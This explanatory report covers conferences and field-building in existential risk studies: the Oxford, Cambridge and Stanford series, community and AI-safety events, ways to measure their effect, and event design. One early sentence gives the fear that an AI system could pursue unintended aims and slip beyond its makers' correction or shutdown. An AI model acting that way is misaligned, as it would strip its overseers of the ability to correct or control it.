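# Conferences and field-building on existential risk: how they are organised, what they achieve and whom they reach

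## What are gatherings on existential risk meant to do?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss, such as a global collapse from which humanity never recovers. It is the extreme case of global catastrophic risk, the risk of death or severe harm to a large share of humanity. Scholars disagree about how much harm counts as a global catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, whose 2008 book made the wider term known, set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, uses a loss of at least 10% of the world's population, and others have proposed 25%. Covid-19 meets the 2008 threshold if the upper estimates of about 20 million deaths are right. The 1918 influenza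 may have killed 100 million people, but it falls short of the 10% threshold because it killed at most 5.4% of the world's population at the time.

Nuclear war is the oldest example. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight, and the failed harvests could starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. In biotechnology, the fear is that an engineered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could release it on purpose, and that it would spread beyond governments' control. In AI, the fear is that a system could pursue aims its makers did not intend, and that they could no longer correct it or switch it off.

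Existential risk studies is the academic field that examines these dangers and how to reduce them. Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002, and philosophers did much of the early work. Climate modellers, food scientists, biologists and political scientists have joined since. The field overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists have funded and staffed much of the work, and they run a conference series and a web forum that the field uses, so the movement has been involved in nearly every stage of this history.

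### Why the field depends on meetings

Newcomers to an established discipline find colleagues through departments, journals and learned societies, but existential risk studies has few of these. Sundaram and Mani note that very few institutions use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" to describe what they do. Much of the writing is in reports, on web forums or in Google Documents that colleagues share informally.

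*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic picture of the field, using data on its publications. The team collected all 3,437 documents in the open database OpenAlex that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and linked those that cite the same works. They found no journal that spans the whole field. Sorting the papers by topic showed that *Futures*, which had looked like a candidate, was prominent only among the foundational texts, and that *AI & Society* appeared only among papers on AI and on reasoning about risk.

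About half of the documents were left out of the network because they had too little in common with the rest. Some of this is noise, since people also write about the "existential risk" to an industry, and the database garbles some reference lists. But when the team checked the excluded documents by hand, they found relevant books and a large group of critiques of the field.

Nuclear war is missing from the map because researchers have studied it since 1945 in a separate community, and most of their work has no bibliographic link to the newer literature, even though this line of thought began with the atomic scientists' warnings. Technical work on AI is missing because researchers often post it on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site that scholarly databases do not cover.

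Meetings can bring these people together, so Jehn and colleagues recommend more conferences and regular workshops across topics. They are less sure about a new journal, because the field may be too small to sustain one and its members might do better to publish in journals that other disciplines already read. The same doubt applies to meetings, though they do not press it. A biologist who worries about engineered pathogens could plausibly change more minds at a congress of microbiologists than among people who already share her worry.

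### Five kinds of venue

Field-building is deliberate work to give a research area more people, skills, money, meeting places and standing. Few organisations describe it as openly as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Its job advert for two lecturers on a new master's course, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024), said the course would "credential new cohorts of researchers and practitioners" and carry the field into new sectors and parts of the world. Courses are one of the five main kinds of venue for field-building.

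| Venue | Who attends | Usual length | Intended product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic conference | Researchers and students, often anyone who registers | One to three days | Papers, and criticism of unfinished work |
| Closed expert workshop | Specialists and officials whom the organisers invite | A day or a few days | A report, a joint statement or a research plan |
| Community conference | Members of a movement, and newcomers who apply | A weekend | Contacts, job moves, collaborations |
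| Unconference | People active in the area, who propose and lead the sessions | An afternoon to a few days | Discussion of what participants find pressing; new projects |
| Fellowship or course | Students and career-changers who pass a selection | Weeks to a year or so | Trained people, with a piece of research or a degree |

CSER's own conference is an academic one. Tickets for the edition of 17 and 18 September 2026 were on open sale, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*. C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* reports that the organisers invited posters on climate, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics and promised a five-minute talk to everyone whose poster was accepted, so a doctoral student could present unfinished work. The conference also makes room for criticism. In the 2024 programme, CSER's *Cambridge Conference on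 Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), two respondents follow the keynote speaker. CSER reports that many of the fifteen articles in one journal special issue were first presented at the 2016 conference. These articles are a countable output, although the authors might have written them anyway.

Closed workshops give up openness so that organisers can choose who attends. CSER has held more than thirty, according to its *About us*, on subjects such as the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population). A higher-profile closed meeting took place at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026, the day the Cambridge conference was due to open. According to The Standard's *King Charles warns tech bosses of 'existential dangers' of AI* (2026), King Charles III addressed guests including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang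 of Nvidia, and Buckingham Palace hoped the day would start a process towards common principles for AI.

The best-known community conferences are EA Global, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, and EAGx, which regional organisers run. Both include talks, but experienced attendees spend much of their time in pre-booked one-to-one meetings.

An unconference has no programme committee. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports from an even less structured gathering, a picnic in a San Francisco park. The community organiser Dony Christie chose the spot because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he hoped people from the two companies would meet there and work out a deal. About two dozen people from start-ups, large technology firms, research non-profits and protest groups came during the afternoon and argued about whether AI safety is an engineering problem.

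Courses and fellowships last the longest and are the most selective. The Cambridge master's course covers the field's methods and the realities of policymaking, and the university also intends it to teach students the pitfalls of irresponsible research on extreme risks. The different kinds of venue also contribute to one another. For example, the university expects CSER's doctoral students to present their work every year at one of the centre's events, which may be a weekly seminar or the conference.

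### From an invitation to a piece of work

Most of these events rely on an assumed causal chain in which a person hears of the event, is admitted, learns something or meets someone there, changes her plans, and then does work that would not otherwise exist.

Inês, an invented example, is a virologist in Recife who could do good work on pandemic preparedness. She may never hear of the conference, because the organisers announced it on a forum she does not read. If she applies, a reviewer who has not heard of her university may turn her down, or she may get a place but be unable to afford the flight. If she attends, she may spend two days listening to talks she could have watched at home. Or she may meet the head of a biosecurity group in London, who urges her to switch fields, and fly home determined to do so. Even then, her current grant may have two years to run and the London group may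 have no vacancy, so that by spring she is back on her old project.

Failure at the last link is harder to see. Suppose Inês does join the London group. The organisers would count her as a success, and she might well agree. But she may have applied a month before the conference. Or the group might otherwise have hired an equally good virologist who would have done the same research. Or her old laboratory may have lost vaccine work that was worth as much as what she does now.

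Because each link depends on the one before, the losses multiply. In a made-up example, 200 of 1,000 people as well suited as Inês hear of the conference, 100 attend, 60 make a useful contact and 12 change their plans. If 8 of the 12 would have made the change anyway, the event made the difference for 4 people in 1,000. Organisers can disagree about what to fix because they could double that result either by reaching twice as many people, provided that the extra people are as promising as the rest, or by persuading twice as many attendees to follow through. Reaching more people takes advertising, while getting more attendees to follow through may take jobs and grants that a conference organiser does not control.

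### What a satisfaction score leaves out

The 4 people in that example represent the conference's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the event. For a single person, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the value of the work she does after attending and Y₀ is the value of the work she would have done without attending. Nobody can observe both, so an evaluator has to estimate Y₀, usually from people who did not attend. The less these people resemble the attendees, the less reliable the estimate. Similar people are hard to find because those who apply to a conference on existential risk are often already looking for a way into the field, and many would have found one without the conference.

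Organisers mostly publish figures on attendees' satisfaction and the connections they make. *10 Years of EA Global*, an anniversary post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an average satisfaction score of 8.6 out of 10 since 2018. It also reports more than 155,000 "meaningful connections" among over 18,000 attendees, or between eight and nine each, based on surveys in which attendees count the contacts they consider useful. A gathering can score highly and still have no effect. Someone who already knows many of the attendees may enjoy the weekend and return to the same job. A low score can also hide a benefit, as when a student leaves unhappy after hearing that her project is hopeless, then starts a better one.

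Attendees of EA Global also rated it five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. This is a more relevant measure because it compares the conference with an alternative, but attendees have to guess what they would have gained elsewhere that weekend and how valuable a new acquaintance will turn out to be. People who chose to attend are also the most inclined to guess generously.

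Organisers of expert workshops rely on testimony in a similar way. In *Past Events*, FAR.AI, a non-profit that runs the Alignment Workshop for AI researchers, quotes a professor who says that, for the time it takes, the workshop is the most productive academic event he has attended. His praise is some evidence that the workshop is well run, but he does not say what he would have worked on without it.

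Even when people at a gathering have really changed their plans, the gathering may not be the cause. At the picnic in San Francisco, Marketplace found Matthew Khoriaty, who had recently turned down a software job at Amazon with a salary of nearly $200,000 to take a fellowship with Pivotal, an AI safety non-profit, for a third of the pay. Giving up that much money is much better evidence of a change of plans than a tick on a feedback form, but he had made the decision before the picnic. The fellowship may not have caused the change either, since he might have found a similar post elsewhere if Pivotal had not offered him a place.

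The difference gatherings make can also be negative. On 13 November 2026 researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" and debated, among other things, whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that some people fear frightening predictions about AI serve as advertising, because they convince governments that the technology would give its owner an overwhelming advantage and strengthen the case for investing in it. Participants cited the ozone layer as a case where warnings helped. Mounting evidence of damage supported the warnings, and governments agreed to curb the pollution.

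## How did conferences on existential risk begin and spread?

Scientists met to discuss catastrophic technologies long before existential risk studies had a name. Physicists discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and biologists discussed genetic engineering at Asilomar in California in 1975. These meetings each dealt mainly with one danger, and most attendees were invited experts. In July 2008 a conference in Oxford covered many dangers and let people register through a website. Cambridge began a regular series in 2016, and Stanford followed in 2021.

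### A book and a conference in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom directed in Oxford's philosophy faculty, hosted the 2008 conference. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), it ran from 17 to 20 July at the Saïd Business School. Speakers covered nuclear terrorism, pandemics, climate change, nanotechnology, comets, supernovae, social collapse and the insurance industry's part in measuring risk. The school's list of topics does not include AI, although the book that Bostrom and Ćirković published that month has a chapter on it.

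The organisers hoped to "increase academic interest in this neglected area", according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008). They also wanted a place to discuss problems of method that the specialists shared. An astronomer who studies comets and a physician who studies influenza know little of each other's subject, but both have to estimate the chance of an event with few or no precedents and persuade a government to pay for protection against something that will probably not happen during its term. One session topic, the cognitive biases that distort people's judgement of catastrophes, was relevant to all the specialists.

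The Oxford conference's book was published before the event, not afterwards as is usual for academic conferences. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* records that Oxford University Press published the 576-page collection on 3 July, two weeks before the conference opened. IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a participant's post for a think tank on emerging technologies, describes the conference as a way to bring together some of the book's contributors. The editors had therefore already chosen many of the speakers, and open registration mattered mostly for the audience. The conference also publicised the book. The same post mentions advance coverage from CNN and three articles in the magazine *Reason*, and Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) reported on the event the following week.

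Two reports came out of the gathering. For one, the Future of Humanity Institute asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The institute called the survey informal, and the respondents had chosen to attend a four-day conference on catastrophic risks, so their answers are weak evidence of what scientists in general believed. The other report came from a one-day workshop that the institute ran with Oxford's Policy Foresight Programme on 21 July, the day after the conference closed. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) sets out the discussion and the participants' recommendations to government. Holding the workshop straight after the conference was an inexpensive way to bring visiting experts together with people who work on policy, and Cambridge later attached workshops to its own conference.

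### Cambridge from 2016

CSER opened its first conference more than eight years later, at Clare College on 12 December 2016. In the invitation, the organisers cited five years of rapid growth in the "xrisk ecosystem", a term used by Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and CSER. They wanted people in the field to decide where to direct their efforts over the rest of the decade.

The first edition gave a day to each of three fields. Monday was for machine intelligence, Tuesday for biodiversity, climate and other environmental risks, and Wednesday for bioengineering. According to Cambridge Global Food Security (2016), participants discussed the same three questions each day: what people currently understood about the risks and how to reduce them, what history could teach about earlier attempts by academics, companies and governments to deal with them, and what the community should do next. The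 questions were repeated because they made it easier to apply lessons from one field to another. Biologists, for example, had argued with regulators and the public about modified organisms for decades, while researchers worried about advanced AI had barely started. But the common questions only helped people who stayed all three days to make these comparisons.

CSER drew speakers from well beyond its own circle, including the science policy director of the Royal Society, an executive of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, and the secretary general of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences. The meeting led to a special issue of the journal *Futures*. In their introduction, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thank the referees as well as the conference team, so papers presented in Cambridge still had to pass review before publication.

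During the same week, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, tried to reach academics another way, by organising a session at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis in San Diego. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *SRA 2016 Annual Meeting* (2016) describes the session as part of the institute's ongoing presence there. The speakers had only an hour and forty minutes to cover nuclear winter, deterrence, technology forecasting and the values of advanced machines, but risk analysts who had come to the meeting for other reasons could attend.

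The second Cambridge conference, at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018, was open only to people CSER had invited, according to a guest's blog post, *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018). In their report, Beard and Rhodes describe it as a chance for the centre and the communities around it to reflect on their work, learn more from other disciplines, and deal with the practical difficulties of building a "science" of existential risk. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which had also supported the 2016 conference, paid for the research project behind the event, and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation added money for workshops. Neither foundation belongs to the effective altruism movement, so at this stage the series did not depend on the movement's donors, who paid for much of the field.

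CSER planned the next edition of its conference for 6 and 7 April 2020 but postponed it along with other events, according to its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020). The conference looked back at *Our Final Century*, the 2003 book by the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave the keynote. The speakers included a NASA official, a climate scientist, an anthropologist and an ethicist of international development. CSER posted videos of the talks online.

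The April 2022 conference, held over three days in Cambridge and online, was the most open in the series. According to *Free to attend* (2022), the in-person places were already full, but anyone could follow every panel and lecture online for free. CSER also invited short online talks, which could be on any subject and in any style as long as they were relevant, according to PhilEvents' *CFP* (2021).

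By then the organisers had stopped dividing the programme by type of danger. They built the 2022 conference around three themes: how to study future risks, what to learn from real catastrophes, and how to organise a global response. Speakers came from a British defence think tank, the United Nations' disaster-risk office and the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022* (2022) calls the series the leading regular gathering for scholars and policymakers in the field. The organisers are not neutral judges of that, but the only comparable academic series in 2022 was Stanford's, which was a year old.

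CSER pushed the same approach further on 17 and 18 September 2024. It asked for submissions on five questions, and none of them belonged to a single hazard:

- how shocks spread through a connected world, and what researchers on catastrophic risk can learn from those who study whole systems;
- what historians can add, beyond the very long time spans that the field usually draws on;
- which dangers researchers have neglected, such as antimicrobial resistance and pollution, which do their damage slowly;
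- how to bring global catastrophes into ordinary planning for disasters;
- whether intergovernmental bodies are up to the job.

CSER acknowledged in the call that outsiders sometimes see the field as fixated on a few hazards, and it asked about neglected dangers in response. The conference was in person again, and the tickets sold out. Participants could come a day early for workshops.

For 2026 the organisers partly returned to the plan of the first edition and devoted most sessions to one type of danger each. Nuclear weapons, which had no separate day in 2016, shared a session with geopolitics, and C2D3 also lists an open poster session for any related subject. Governance was the common theme. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026) gave Magdalene College as the venue and 24 August as the last day to book. These notices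 all date from before the event, so they cannot confirm that it went ahead as planned. CSER's page of past conferences cannot confirm it either, since it stops at 2022 and omits even the sold-out 2024 edition.

### Stanford: from a class to a conference

The Stanford series began with an undergraduate course called "Preventing Human Extinction", taught by Stephen Luby, a physician who studies infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science and other knowledge systems. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative grew out of their collaboration, according to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* reports that the initiative includes around 20 undergraduates.

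Sources differ on when the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative began. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) reports an official launch in May 2020, while *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, from the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation, gives 2019 as the founding year. Both can be right, because Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, had already supported the work in December 2019. It later recommended another $1.5 million over two years for student education. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* also lists $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruists therefore had a much larger part in the initiative's early budget than in Cambridge's first two conferences.

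Their influence also shows in how the students designed the first conference, which took place online on 17 and 18 April 2021. It carried a university's name but was in most respects a community conference. *Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference* listed one-to-one networking ahead of talks, and promised that collaborators, mentors, funders and employers would be able to find one another. Applicants filled in a form that took about five minutes, and those accepted paid nothing and could have a free copy of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The speakers included Ord, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. Before the event, *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* by kuhanj (2021), one of the organisers, invited readers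 of the Effective Altruism Forum to suggest questions and vote on them.

The second edition, on 26 and 27 February 2022, was again free, virtual and by application, but the organisers wanted a more senior audience. According to *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, it was mainly for faculty, graduate students and professionals, with some places kept for undergraduates and others who already knew the subject well. The advertised speakers included Sam Bankman-Fried, whom the organisers described as an existential risk philanthropist. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November.

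In April 2023 the conference changed character. The organisers had put out a call for papers, and more than 40 people presented or sat on panels in addition to the keynote speakers. The theme was how risks interact. A drought might raise the odds of a war between two nuclear powers, and soot from that war would then ruin harvests the drought had already reduced. Adding up separate estimates for drought and war misses the extra danger from the link between them. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Third Annual Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* contrasts this approach with the usual scholarship, which concentrates on a handful of major threats. CSER took up much the same theme in Cambridge the following year, and one of Stanford's keynote speakers in 2023 was Luke Kemp, a CSER researcher who studies how past societies collapsed.

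The meeting was free and hybrid. According to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* (2023), the organisers reviewed sign-ups for in-person places to get a mixed audience from inside and outside Stanford, and they considered everyone they turned down in person for a virtual place instead. They could not pay for travel or sponsor visas, so a researcher abroad might be accepted in person but still have to watch from home.

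The papers became a book, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*. It has 19 chapters between an introduction and a conclusion, so at most about half of the 40-odd speakers can have contributed a chapter each. The subjects are unusually broad for this field, and include terrorists who might want to kill everyone, an aesthetics of existential risk, a proposed international panel on global catastrophes, and why voters give governments little credit for preventing disasters. Two chapters deal with AI by name, one on its psychological effects and one on fairness. Two more cover nuclear war, one of them by Florian Ulrich Jehn, who later led the study of the field's publications. Few of these chapters would have fitted the 2021 programme, which included sessions for people looking for mentors and jobs.

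The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) has also published *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*. After that conference, SERI shortened the event to one day and called it a symposium. The 2025 symposium, on 4 April, dealt with how global problems and the policies meant to solve them can create new risks. Seats were first come, first served, with no review of applicants, and others could watch a live stream. The 2026 symposium, on 3 April, was about emerging technologies. Its seats filled in advance, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026), though people could still try to get a seat at the door.

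Both announcements advertise experts "from across the Bay Area". *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* (2026), the Effective Altruism Forum post advertising the 2026 event, is aimed at readers in or around the area and mentions a first showing of student research. Five years earlier, the organisers brought together speakers from Oxford, Yale, MIT and Mexico's Autonomous Institute of Technology, because nobody had to travel. A local symposium is cheaper and easier to run, and the Bay Area has enough specialists to fill a day. But people watching a live stream elsewhere cannot join the lunch conversations, and panellists from one region are more likely to share the same assumptions.

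### Where the two series differ

| | Cambridge | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Researchers and policymakers | Academics, professionals and students; since 2025 mainly people in the Bay Area, plus online viewers |
| Admission | By invitation in 2018; online places for anyone in 2022; paid tickets in 2024 and 2026 | Free; by application or reviewed sign-up until 2023, by simple registration in 2025 |
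| Format | Two or three days every second year or so, normally in person | Two days online in 2021 and 2022; hybrid in 2023; one day in person with a stream in 2025 and 2026 |
| Published output | Journal special issue (2016), report (2018), videos (2020) | Proceedings for 2023 and 2024 |

Cambridge has kept roughly the same event for a decade but changed who may attend. Stanford's conference has kept its price, but almost everything else about it has changed. One reason may be that its early editions were organised by students, who leave when they graduate. By 2023 the conference was calling for papers, a security research centre co-sponsored it, and Stanford academics rather than undergraduates edited the book.

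The publications from the Cambridge and Stanford conferences are hard to rank. The *Futures* special issue was peer-reviewed and appeared in a journal that people outside the field read. Stanford's proceedings carry less weight with hiring committees, but they included authors who might have waited years to find a suitable journal. Cambridge has not produced a similar collection from every later conference, and its 2024 call invited abstracts for talks without promising to publish them.

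### Other places to go

By the early 2020s, people who wanted to meet others in the field had more conferences to choose from. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation founded in 2021, held one that October with speakers from several countries. *Existential Risk Conference 7-8 Oct 2021* (2021), a post by one of the speakers, links to recordings of the talks. The meeting in Vienna on 13 November 2026 took its date from a scientific joke. In 1960, according to Hindustan Times, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that human population growth would run to infinity on that day.

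Community conferences offered help with finding work, which academic ones mostly lacked. EAGxBerkeley took place in Oakland, across the bay from Stanford, in December 2022. Its organisers received 900 applications, registered 600 people and estimate that 550 to 600 came. They ran 110 sessions and a careers fair with 31 organisations. A student who wanted to work on pandemics would have had good reason to choose this over a day of papers. Stanford's own conference, which had advertised mentors and employers in 2021, moved towards papers the following spring, making the two events less alike.

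AI researchers also began to hold their own meetings. Some are workshops for people who build and test AI systems, such as the Alignment Workshop that FAR.AI runs. Others cover questions that people used to discuss at general conferences on existential risk. MINT's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024), from a group of philosophers who study AI, started from the puzzle that companies were racing to build a technology they themselves called potentially catastrophic, and addressed how to weigh such dangers against more predictable harms. According to PHILOS-L's *The Large-Scale Risks of AI*, the organisers of a conference in Leuven in June 2026 wanted papers on what "existential risk" means and how to assign a probability to something that has never happened, as well as ideas from nuclear safety regulation. Participants in Oxford in 2008 had discussed the same problem of unprecedented events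 with comets and pandemics in mind. Philosophers of AI can now work on it at meetings within their own field, without contact with researchers in fields such as epidemiology.

The number of people the general conferences lost this way is uncertain. Finding out would require following the same researchers over several years to see which invitations they stopped accepting. Cambridge filled its places in 2022 and sold out in 2024, and Stanford's symposium was full in 2026, but other people may have taken the places of those who left. If the AI specialists have gone elsewhere, the remaining attendees will hear less about the danger that many of the field's donors consider most urgent, and the AI specialists will hear less about how public health officials or arms controllers handled similar problems.

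### Oxford without its institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, which had hosted the 2008 conference, closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's philosophy faculty had barred it from hiring and raising funds since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The conference calendar barely changed. Cambridge had been running the main academic series for more than seven years by then, and held its sold-out edition five months after the closure.

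The closure of the Oxford institute affected the supply of speakers and the work that surrounds a conference. Ord was at the institute when he spoke at Stanford in 2021. Anders Sandberg, who photographed the 2008 meeting, spoke at Cambridge's 2020 conference and later co-wrote a chapter on collective intelligence in Stanford's 2023 proceedings. Researchers like these can keep attending conferences from new posts, so they were not lost to the field. But Oxford lost a centre that could invite people from a dozen disciplines, survey them while they were in town and publish the results under its own name.

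The two surviving series also depend on small teams inside universities, but these are less vulnerable than the Oxford institute was. Luby and Edwards hold teaching posts at Stanford that would exist without the initiative. CSER's master's course brings in students and gives Cambridge a reason to keep employing lecturers in the subject when a research grant runs out.

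## How is a conference designed, and what does it cost?

Organisers make most of the decisions that shape a conference before anyone applies for a place, and each decision limits the next. The six volunteers who ran Catalyst, a one-day biosecurity summit in San Francisco on 22 February 2020, could not invite speakers until they had agreed what the event was for, and could not attract participants until some speakers had accepted. They had allowed six months for this, but a family emergency made them postpone the summit from October to February. They later concluded that it would probably have gone badly on the original date, and they advise others to allow eight to ten months.

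### From purpose to programme

The organisers of EAGxCambridge ranked three aims in order of priority: connecting effective altruists across the United Kingdom, bringing in people with few contacts, and inspiring attendees to act. A ranking like this helps to settle disagreements about spending. An organiser who values contacts over ideas will spend more on rooms where people can hear each other than on speakers' flights. Catalyst's team cut travel costs by moving towards local speakers. It also slightly favoured applicants from the Bay Area because they could keep meeting after the summit.

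An event's intended audience can affect its name. Zurich AI Safety Day drew more than 200 people to the university ETH Zurich on 27 September 2025. Its organisers wanted to reach people who already worked on AI, at the university or at companies such as Google DeepMind, and thought "AI safety" would appeal to them more than "effective altruism". They aimed to give 40% of places to newcomers to AI safety and the rest to people with experience in it, and ended up with 36.5% newcomers. The event needed enough newcomers to recruit from, but not so many that the specialists would spend all day answering the same questions. Staff from attending organisations told the organisers that the balance was good.

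A conference's size depends partly on what venues are available. Catalyst's team wanted about 100 people and several rooms, but many pleasant venues for 100 have only one room, and conference centres were far beyond the budget. They settled for a venue with loosely divided spaces, and one participant complained about the noise.

Organisers then have to choose among the applicants. For Catalyst, two organisers scored each application from 1 to 5, accepted everyone with a high average and discussed the marginal cases in a long meeting. Selection took only about ten hours of work. The first round, in which they accepted 59 of 73 applicants, closed more than two months before the summit, which gave them time to see which kinds of people were missing and approach them directly. They charged nothing because they thought filling in the application showed enough commitment. EAGxAmsterdam, held from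 12 to 14 December 2025, had both an application form and a ticket price of about €120.

A conference's programme depends on which speakers accept. EAGxCambridge's organisers wanted a balance of subjects, with AI, biosecurity and global health as the top priorities. They ended up with nine talks or workshops on AI, four on biosecurity and fifteen on effective altruism itself. About 65% of the people they invited to speak about effective altruism were interested, compared with 39% for AI and 33% for biosecurity. The biosecurity figure could easily have been different, since it comes from only 15 invitations, but people inside a movement have an obvious reason to accept its invitations. The organisers also sent a late batch of invitations from lists that already leaned towards AI. They advise starting early and tracking the balance of subjects as replies come in.

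Cancellations change the programme again. Four of Catalyst's 19 confirmed speakers did not present, and the team filled the gaps by moving short talks around. Gaps were harder to fill in Zurich because the sessions had different lengths.

The choice of format also matters. Catalyst's participants rated one-to-one conversations the most valuable part of the day and a "design jam" the second most valuable. In the design jam, small groups worked on open problems and then reported back in 90 seconds each. The two workshops were overcrowded, but workshops were hard to arrange because they require more from a presenter than talks do, and one person ended up running both. At EAGxAmsterdam, sessions that combined a short talk with a moderated conversation had an average rating of 4.93 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for ordinary talks. The organisers may have given the new format to their best speakers,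 which may explain part of the gap.

### Meetings by appointment

Many organisers in this field think the most valuable part of a conference happens outside the talks. A participant in the 2025 Paris conference on safe and ethical AI put networking at 70 to 90% of the value such an event can and should provide. This was a personal estimate, but it explains why organisers devote so much effort to a piece of software.

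A meeting app lets attendees find one another before they arrive. They write profiles describing their work, what they want help with and what they can offer. They then browse other profiles, request meetings at free times, and get a timetable that combines these meetings with the talks. Swapcard, the app that EA Global and EAGx use, also shows the floor plan, takes bookings for small sessions and collects feedback.

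One reason not to leave meetings to chance is that attendees can easily miss the people who could help them. Suppose a virologist who wants to move into pandemic policy attends a conference of 650 people, and 20 of the other 649 could help her. If she talks to 15 strangers at random, she will meet an average of about 0.46 people who could help (15 × 20/649), and she has a 62% chance of meeting none.

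A larger conference would improve her odds only if she could search for the useful people. If attendance doubles and the mix of people stays the same, there are 40 useful people instead of 20, but the crowd is also twice as large, so without searching, the expected number she meets is still about 0.46. An app for searching attendees is therefore more valuable at EA Global London, with 1,596 attendees, than at Catalyst, with about 100.

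Real encounters are less random than this. People at a talk on pathogens are likely to share an interest in pathogens, and a friend may introduce the virologist to the right person. She may also not know whom to search for. Of the 85 people who answered a survey in Zurich, 67% included one-to-one networking among the most meaningful parts of the day, 58% informal connections and 50% the organisation fair, where more than 20 groups had stands during lunch. The gap between one-to-one and informal contact is only about eight people. Chance meetings evidently worked for many of them, though Zurich was less than half the size of the Paris conference.

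Appointments also leave less time for the rest of the conference. The Paris participant ideally wanted half an hour with each of the 20 most relevant people, which comes to ten hours, the entire length of Zurich AI Safety Day. Attendees can fit this into a weekend conference if they skip many of the talks, and EA Global makes skipping them easier by putting recordings online.

A conference app helps people arrange good meetings only if they know how to use it. Zurich's organisers set up Swapcard late and did not present some of its networking features, so attendees had more trouble finding the right people. EAGxAmsterdam's attendees rated the app only 3.74 out of 5 and complained of crashes and confusing navigation. Catalyst's organisers had tried simpler tools, a group chat and a spreadsheet where participants could propose discussions, but almost everyone ignored them. Free time worked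 better there. The organisers never scheduled more than an hour and a half of listening in a row, and participants had most of the conversations they valued during the breaks.

### The dispute over Paris

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before governments met there for the AI Action Summit. It was held at the headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025), the speakers included its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Maria Ressa and Joseph Stiglitz. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes the conference as free and by invitation,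 for people who had submitted a statement of interest or an abstract.

The participant who valued networking so highly praised the venue, the smooth organisation and the mix of people from AI safety and AI ethics, but had two complaints. The first was that attendees had no good way to find the people they most needed to meet, so newcomers stayed with colleagues they already knew and more experienced conference-goers introduced themselves to strangers more or less at random. The second was that policymakers, whom both communities want to influence, were almost absent. Someone had told the participant, who did not check the claim, that only a couple of the roughly 650 attendees had any government affiliation.

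A reader who seemed to know the association's plans replied that it was seriously considering Swapcard for 2026. The reader accepted the criticism about policymakers but said that problem was much harder to solve. The association had secured its funding only in late 2024, when many senior officials had already filled their calendars for February. The event was also new and had competition that week.

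Some of that competition was in the same building. On 7 February, from 11:30 to 13:00, the OECD held an event at its headquarters to launch a scheme for AI companies to report on how they follow a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries. An official interested in AI governance could have gone to the launch without attending the conference. This supports the reply's explanation, although the OECD's notice doesn't give attendance figures for the launch.

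Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the association closed the conference with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. If the rumour was right and officials were absent, that weakened the ending, because officials reading the document later could not tell its drafters in person which points their ministries would reject.

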